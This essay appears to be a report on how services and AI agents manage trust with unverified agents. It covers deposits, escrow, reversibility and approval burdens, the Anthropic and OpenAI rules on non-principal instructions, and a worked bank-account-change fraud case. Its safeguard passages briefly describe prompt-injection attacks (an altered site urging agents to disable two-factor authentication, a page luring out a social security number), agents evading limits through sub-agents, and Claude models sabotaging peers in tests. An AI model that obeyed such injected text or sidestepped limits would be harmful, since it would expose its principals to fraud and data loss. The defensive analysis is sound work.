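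A $50 carton of gloves is still above the limit. The marketplace could raise the deposit to $250 or detect fraud after two dealings instead of five. But early detection is difficult because gloves take time to arrive. If delivery takes two weeks and the seller makes ten sales a day, it can make 140 sales before the first buyer complains, which reduces A to 71 cents. The marketplace can bring d back to five by allowing only five undelivered orders at a time.

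*AgentValve* limits the total at risk, so nobody has to estimate d. A new provider pays a fee, W, and a trusted member of the network then extends it trust worth the same amount. Each payment that relies on this trust uses up part of it until the buyer reports on the deal. A good report frees that part for new payments, and a bad one destroys it. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit set by honest members' trust. But the system also frees the trust if the buyer misses the reporting deadline, so the deadline must be later than when a buyer would discover the fraud. The fee is also non-refundable, so a $100 fee costs an honest seller the whole $100, whereas a $100 deposit held for six months costs it about $2.50 in lost interest at 5% a year.

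The basic calculation also ignores what a seller could earn honestly. *Tempting the Agent* includes this in a model where the seller's stake is a share of the trade it handles. If the seller can steal a share θ of that trade, earns a share f by dealing honestly, and pays a for each dollar tied up in the stake, immediate theft stops paying when the stake reaches

(θ − f) / (1 − a).

This leaves aside future business, the cost of good service and the cost of starting again. If θ is 1, f is 0.1 and a is 0.02, the stake must be about 92% of the trade's value. A seller that expects years of business needs less deterrence. But a good reputation also brings larger orders, which are worth more to steal, so the marketplace shouldn't raise a seller's limit based on its reputation alone.

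### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation compares the attacker's gain with the attacker's cost, but the damage can be much larger than the gain. A vandal who deletes a marketplace's order records may earn nothing and cause $10,000 of damage. Someone who steals and sells a dental practice's patient files may gain far less than the patients lose. A service therefore also has to limit its own possible loss.

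Running many identities at once makes fraud profitable if the identities share a cost, but not if the attacker pays the full cost of each. For example, if two marketplaces rely on the same $100 deposit, a seller can take $100 from each and lose only one deposit. A service also needs to limit its total exposure to newcomers, because a thousand new sellers could all cheat on the same day, before any complaint arrives.

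When an attacker uses a stolen identity, c is only what it costs to steal or buy the login, because the real owner loses the deposit. The attacker also inherits any higher limit the owner has earned.

### Who bears the cost of each safeguard?

A service can lower A or d or raise c in several ways, and each puts a burden on somebody.

| Safeguard | Effect | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only access** | Lowers A by preventing purchases and changes | Agents that came to do more than read |
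| **Spending cap** | Lowers A | Honest agents with large orders |
| **Rate limit** | Lowers d | Busy honest agents |
| **Escrow** | Lowers A by holding payment until delivery | Sellers, who wait for their money, and whoever settles disputes |
| **Reversible actions** | Lowers A if somebody notices in time | The service, which stores old versions, and anyone who must wait for a deal to become final |
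| **Deposit** | Raises c | Honest newcomers with little cash |
| **Fresh human approval** | Lowers A and d | The person who has to answer |

Escrow works well for the sale of a $50 carton of gloves. The buyer pays a third party, which passes the money to the seller when the carton arrives. A seller with no gloves gets nothing, but the buyer has to open the box before confirming delivery, and a dishonest buyer could deny receiving it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a similar standard for AI agents, in which a third party would hold an agent's fee until somebody had checked its work. An agent that also needed to handle the client's money would first have to put up collateral.

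A deposit can compensate victims as well as deter cheats. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent's provider deposits collateral and fixes the payout for each broken promise in advance, such as 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) when the agent emails an unknown recipient. The fund pays claims in the order they arrive. If the provider deposited only enough for one payout and a hijacked agent harms ten people, nine have to wait until the fund has more money.

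### Controls for an agent that carries no evidence

Loosemore recommends limits on the action itself when a request carries no evidence of who is acting, such as one from an agent inside a customer's browser. The limits are a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A valid login shows only that somebody controls the account, not that a human is pressing the buttons. The service can apply the same limits to everyone, so it doesn't need to detect the agent.

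The confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent doesn't control. If the question appears in the browser, the agent can click "yes", and email may be no safer. In *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed*, Loosemore (2026) describes giving an agent access to his email so it could work out which saw he owned and buy a new blade. An agent with that access might also have been able to answer an emailed confirmation. He protected himself with a temporary virtual card linked to £20, which limited what he could lose without any help from the shop.

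Confirmation works only if the service knows whom to ask. If an agent isn't using a customer's account, the service can't contact its principal, and only the service's own staff can approve the request.

Receipts also have limited use. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reported that Google's payment protocol for agents creates records for use in disputes, but doesn't help a user whose agent has bought something without approval. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) described a related problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A useful receipt would record both the spending and the authorization.

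### Which actions can a service undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from read-only to irreversible. An action is fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or organisation responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing a patient's address is therefore irreversible, even if somebody deletes the page.

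Restoring a backup can also do damage. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, going back to the old version erases the colleague's work. Reid and colleagues point out that cancellation periods work only at human speed. An agent could receive a payment and spend it before anybody opens the complaint. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that few systems can reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions.

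People also disagree about what is reversible. Sufi used AI assistance to review the reversibility ratings of 148 software tools. Only 75 of the approved ratings matched the originals, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unrecognised action as irreversible, which is a sensible default for an unknown agent's request too.

### Defaults for typical requests

These defaults combine reversibility with the possible loss. They are for an agent that has proved nothing about itself.

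| Request | Can the service undo it? | Possible loss | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read a public page** | No, the reader can keep a copy | Usually a little server load | Allow, with a shared limit on requests |
| **Book an appointment** | Yes, until shortly before the appointment | An empty slot and a patient who couldn't get one | Hold the slot briefly and ask for confirmation by phone or a small deposit |
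| **Make or receive a payment** | Sometimes, for a limited time | The full amount | Ship only after the agent's payment has cleared, and pay the agent only through escrow or after delivery |
| **Run code** | Often not | Anything the code can reach | Refuse, or run it in isolation |
| **See private data** | No | Potentially far more than the attacker gains | Refuse until the service has checked the agent's identity and permission |

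The newcomer calculation is little help with bookings, because someone who fills a dental practice's calendar with false appointments may gain nothing. The practice could limit unconfirmed appointments from all unidentified agents combined to three of its twenty daily slots.

A service that has to run a stranger's code can run it in a container, a closed-off environment that the service deletes afterward. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for an organisation's own agents, gives each component a separate file system and supplies passwords only to the components that need them. For a stranger's code, the service should supply no passwords, block network access and limit the running time.

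A deposit isn't enough to justify showing an unknown agent private data, such as patient files. The service can't take the data back once the agent has seen it, and the patients never agreed to risk disclosure in return for a share of the deposit.

### Do strict defaults stifle useful agents?

Strict defaults can turn away a lot of honest business. Suppose 1,000 unidentified agents ask a dental practice for appointments, and 990 are honest. If each honest booking earns $30 and each false one costs $100, accepting them all earns $28,700, while refusing them all earns nothing. If the same agents instead ask for patient records, and each honest request is worth $1 to the practice while each dishonest one costs $10,000, granting them all loses $99,010. Lost business is therefore a strong argument against applying a strict default to every request, but a weak one against applying it to requests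 for private data.

Asking for approval more often can prevent harm, but it also burdens the person who has to answer. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their rules would have required approval before all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. The difference of 11 came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. But in 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. The simpler rule would have required it almost as often. Someone who gets that many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them.

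*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of access controls should also count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. If a service measures only the attacks it stops, stricter rules will always seem better.

An honest agent also needs a way to get more access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and that more serious changes should face more obstacles. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes existing systems that grant temporary credentials on request, after a person or an automated process approves. A marketplace could keep a new seller's limit at $20 but allow a single $500 order through escrow. It could also let sellers choose between a deposit, escrow and proof of identity, so that a seller without much cash or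 without identity documents can still qualify.

Limits on total demand are hardest to justify in public services, where people may have a right to be heard. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. These objections came from people rather than from agents acting alone, and a cap would have blocked valid objections along with weak ones. Such a municipality can ask each taxpayer to confirm their objection, but it still needs enough staff to read every one.

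## What should an agent do when an unverified agent contacts it?

Spending caps and access rules limit what an unverified agent can take, but they don't settle how to respond to it. Even with a $50 cap, the dental practice's buying agent must decide whether to reply to the glove seller, what to tell it and when to involve the dentist. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for their models that cover some of these decisions.

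### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In the announcement, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from anyone who isn't a principal, including other AI agents, as information and not as commands. If Claude is buying gloves for a dentist and the seller's agent writes "order today", Claude should note that the seller wants an order today, then work out what the dentist would want.

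Under the constitution, Claude should also be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion once they are clearly hostile or mean harm. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's own rules have the most authority, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Quoted text and tool output have no authority, and another agent's message will usually reach the model in one of those forms. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking essentially unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate main risk, whereas the old one treated it as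 one cause of a model pursuing the wrong goal.

A message without authority can still affect what the model does. Under the 2025 text, the model ignores instructions that are unrelated to its task, and it follows low-risk instructions that the user clearly intends it to follow. It asks before following one that could have serious side effects. In other cases, it makes its best guess and tells the user that it did. For example, if a dentist asks an agent to buy gloves and the seller wants a reference number on every order, the agent can include one, because the dentist would want the order to go through.

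The two companies agree about authority but approach strangers differently. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions in users but has no matching rule for other agents. The models should instead judge whether another agent is trustworthy, and be wary if it requests information the task doesn't need. Anthropic's rule begins with courtesy, which works well for tone. With payments, though, an agent that waited for clear signs of ill intent would react too late, because a competent impostor would stay polite until it had the money.

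Neither Anthropic's January text nor OpenAI's 2025 text specifies how much evidence makes a peer's claim safe to act on, or explains how to treat ten peers that may be one party. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz objects that many of the revised Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. An agent faces a difficult case when an unknown seller offers it a slightly better price.

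Models also don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior, and both companies acknowledge such gaps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what current models do.

A developer can also accidentally undo the rule about authority. In OpenAI's message format, user messages can also contain miscellaneous data. If the practice's software pastes the seller's text there without quotation marks, the model may treat it as coming from the dentist. OpenAI asks its models to guess where such text begins and ends, but strongly advises developers to mark it as untrusted.

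### A procedure for answering a stranger

These rules and the break-even rule suggest five steps for an agent that receives a message from an unverified peer:

1. Treat the message as information.
2. Check any important claim by a route the sender doesn't control.
3. Disclose only what the task needs.
4. Keep commitments small and reversible.
5. Ask the principal when the stakes rise.

Treating a message as information protects the agent from commands but not from false claims. "Gloves will cost $80 next week" contains no instruction, yet it could lead the agent to buy 40 cartons it doesn't need. Similarly, if the seller writes that the dentist has already approved a payment, the agent knows only that the seller said so, and it can ask the dentist.

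How much the second step helps depends on which contact route the agent uses. Suppose half of all requests to change a supplier's payment account are fraudulent. If the agent calls a number given in the request, an impostor will confirm the change as readily as an honest supplier would, so the probability that the request is genuine stays at 50%. Suppose the agent instead calls the number on an old invoice, and the supplier confirms 95% of genuine changes and mistakenly confirms 0.5% of false ones. A confirmation then raises the probability to 99.5%.

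An attacker can also compromise a channel the agent already trusts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow security instructions on an internal company website that an attacker has altered. The assistant should notice that the instructions include disabling two-factor authentication, and ask the user before doing so. For a large payment, the agent should therefore avoid relying on a single website or mailbox, even a familiar one.

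Agents can disclose information without writing a reply. In an example from OpenAI, a web page offers to check a tax credit if the assistant opens an address containing the user's social security number. Opening the address would send the number to whoever runs the page. It is safer for the agent not to have the information. For example, OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, can pay with a substitute payment credential, which OpenAI says hides the real card details from both the agent and the business.

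An agent should judge each disclosure and also decide what it is willing to tell all unverified agents combined, because several of those agents may be controlled by one party. A business's postcode, usual supplier and monthly order size are each fairly harmless, but an attacker who collects them through three agents can write a very convincing false invoice.

Small commitments can add up too, so the fourth step needs a total limit. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the assistant and the user should agree on what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. In the text's example of a business trip to London, the assistant books nothing until it has proposed a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Under the same text, the assistant should prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. For the gloves, this means asking the seller to hold a carton before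 placing an order that the dentist would have to cancel by phone.

OpenAI requires an assistant that delegates work to make sure the recipients keep to the same limits. A buying agent can't make a stranger's agent obey the dentist's spending cap, so it shouldn't delegate purchases to one. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision lets users explicitly override the rule on side effects, so operators that want this caution shouldn't assume it will always apply.

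People disagree about how often an agent should take the last step, asking a human for approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for every payment, use of credentials and data export. OpenAI, in its 2025 text, allows an agent to spend within an agreed budget and warns that constant requests teach people to approve without thinking.

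A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Suppose asking the dentist costs $2 of their time and prevents 80% of the frauds that the agent would otherwise fall for. Asking is then worthwhile for payments above $250 if the chance of fraud is 1%, and above $50 if it is 5%. A routine $52 order from the usual supplier therefore doesn't need approval, but a payment to an unfamiliar payee usually does.

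The dentist also needs enough information to answer well. She is more likely to pause if her agent writes "An agent I can't verify wants $2,080 sent to a new account, and I haven't reached the wholesaler" than if it asks "Approve $2,080 to the wholesaler?" An operator can add a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes such a check for dots, whose users can also write their own rules about what a dot may do.

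### A supplier asks for an address, then changes its bank account

Suppose the practice now buys from the wholesaler regularly and owes it $2,080 for 40 cartons, with payment due on Friday. On Tuesday, an unknown agent writes that it has taken over the wholesaler's deliveries and asks where to send the next one.

The buying agent answers, "Our street address is on our website. If you have an order from us, please use the delivery details on it." The website is public, so the stranger learns nothing new. The reply also avoids confirming that the practice is a customer or is expecting a delivery, information that would be more useful to a fraudster than the address. This barely inconveniences an honest supplier, who can check the order. If the gloves were going to somebody's home, the agent should give no address at all.

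The stranger replies that the courier leaves in 20 minutes and asks whether the boxes still go to the storeroom on Mill Lane. Even a "yes" would confirm a guess, and "no, it's Hill Lane" would correct one. The agent writes, "I can't confirm delivery details here, so I'll check with the wholesaler." It then opens the wholesaler's ordering site from its own saved link and finds that the order already has a full address. The deadline shouldn't change the answer, because a missed delivery can usually go out the next day. In tests by Xu and colleagues, urgent requests led to more excessive disclosure than open impersonation did.

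The stranger now writes that the wholesaler has changed banks and that Friday's $2,080 should go to a new account. The agent keeps the existing account on file and replies, "We change payment details only after confirming them with the wholesaler through a contact we already have." It puts Friday's payment on hold, tells the dentist, and arranges a call to the number on an old invoice.

The agent has no better evidence about the sender than it had for the address, but the stakes are much higher. If paying on time saves a $20 late fee and paying the wrong account loses $2,080, the agent needs a probability of at least 2,080/2,100, or about 0.99, that the new account is genuine. If it paid the wrong account, the practice would still owe the wholesaler the money. The agent should apply the same threshold even if the sender proves it is the wholesaler's own agent, because somebody may have hijacked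 that agent.

Finally, the stranger says the dentist approved the change last week and offers the number of a "finance manager" who can confirm it. The agent asks the dentist instead of calling the number, and the dentist doesn't remember approving the change.

If the wholesaler says it hasn't changed banks, the agent stops replying, saves the messages and pays the old account on Friday. It also sends the wholesaler a copy of the messages, because other customers may be receiving the same request. If the wholesaler confirms both the new agent and the new account, the probability reaches about 99.5% on the earlier figures, which is enough. The dentist approves the change, and the agent sends $1 as a test. A successful transfer shows only that the account exists, so the agent waits for the wholesaler to confirm through the old contact that the dollar arrived. It then sends the other $2,079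 and deals with the new agent normally.

### Should the agent cooperate first or suspect first?

The strongest reason to cooperate is that a first deal can lead to many more. The practice saves $2 on each carton from the new glove seller, so an honest seller is worth $24 if the practice buys one carton a month for a year. Counting those savings, the threshold for prepaying $50 falls from 0.96 to 50/74, or about 0.68. If the seller accepts payment on delivery, a failed trial might cost only $5 in wasted time, and the threshold falls to 5/29, or about 0.17. A buyer that refuses every stranger never finds the good ones. Refusing them all is also unfair to honest newcomers, who can't earn a record if nobody deals with them.

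This calculation assumes that a seller who delivers once will keep delivering. Reciprocity gives the seller a reason to do so, because the buyer can leave after one bad deal. But this works only if the seller values later orders more than what it could steal now, and the buyer can recognise the seller when it returns.

An attacker with many copies can exploit even a cautious agent. If a trick fools the agent once in 100 attempts, an attacker who tries it through 100 identities has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also vary the wording and keep what works. The practice can reduce this risk by keeping a shared record of refused requests, so that the attacker can't start over with each new conversation. It can also limit trial orders from all strangers combined to three at a time, which caps the loss from failed trials at $15 no matter how many sellers write.

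The agent should be friendly to a stranger and willing to try something small, but suspicious of any request where a mistake would have serious consequences. Being curt with an honest seller gains nothing. Hostility can also be misplaced, as when Claude models in Anthropic's tests sabotaged peers that were only following their own instructions.

### Should an agent trust an apparent copy of itself?

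An unverified agent might claim that it runs on the same model as the buying agent and that the two should therefore trust each other. The buying agent can't confirm from the message which model wrote it. A familiar writing style is a weak reason to trust the sender, because other models can imitate it and anyone can pay to use the same model.

Even a true copy may have different instructions. The importer could use the same model as the dental practice and tell it to get the highest possible price. The buyer would know something useful about how its counterpart tends to reason, but the counterpart would still be working for the importer.

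Philosophers have a better argument for cooperating with a copy. In Friedman and Resnick's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 or 0. If a copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, the agent can expect

2r − 1 from cooperating and 2 − 2r from defecting,

so cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.75.

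The usual objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is correct, but the answer doesn't affect the glove sale. The buyer and the seller have different instructions, information and moves, so the buyer has little reason to think r is as high as 0.75.

Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Suppose a false invoice fools each model one time in ten. If two unrelated models check it independently, it fools both one time in 100. If two copies make exactly the same mistakes, it fools both one time in ten, and the second check adds nothing. A copy that vouches for a seller may only be repeating an error the buyer would have made itself.

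Anthropic's constitution gives copies no special authority. When Claude directs other copies of itself on a task, it should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions, and it shouldn't join other copies in unsafe conduct. An agent can sensibly trust a copy more when the agent's principal runs both and the system delivers their messages over a protected channel. That extra trust comes from knowing who controls the copy, so a different model under the same conditions would deserve it equally.

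### How should an agent that can't prove its identity behave?

The glove seller may be an honest agent with no credentials. It should begin by saying that it is an AI agent, whom it acts for, and that it can't prove this. If its principal wants to stay private, it can say it has a client it can't name, which is better than inventing one.

The agent should also separate what it knows from what it has only been told. "This morning's stock file lists 12 cartons, but I can't see the warehouse" is more useful to a buyer than "in stock". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec expects models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

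An honest introduction doesn't prove anything, because an impostor can copy it word for word. The seller is more convincing if it offers to wait for payment until the gloves arrive. Waiting two weeks for $50 costs it only about 10 cents in interest at 5% a year. But the buyer might not pay, so the seller might prefer escrow. It can also suggest that the buyer find the importer's phone number independently, and give the buyer time to do so.

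An unverified agent's principal may want it to be less than honest. In March 2026, OpenAI described truthfulness as a default that an explicit instruction can override, although its hard rules against illegal conduct still apply. Under Anthropic's stricter constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, though it may decline to answer. An importer who tells its agent to claim falsely that ten other buyers are waiting could therefore get different results from different models. The buyer usually can't tell which model it is dealing with, so it should check the claim or ignore it.

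The seller's agent should accept a receiver's refusal or limit. Mowshowitz reports that under the revised Model Spec, models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If a marketplace allows each unknown seller one order, an agent that sends three sub-agents to take one each is carrying out a small Sybil attack, even if it delivers all three cartons. The agent should fill the one order and tell the importer what proof the marketplace would accept for a higher limit.
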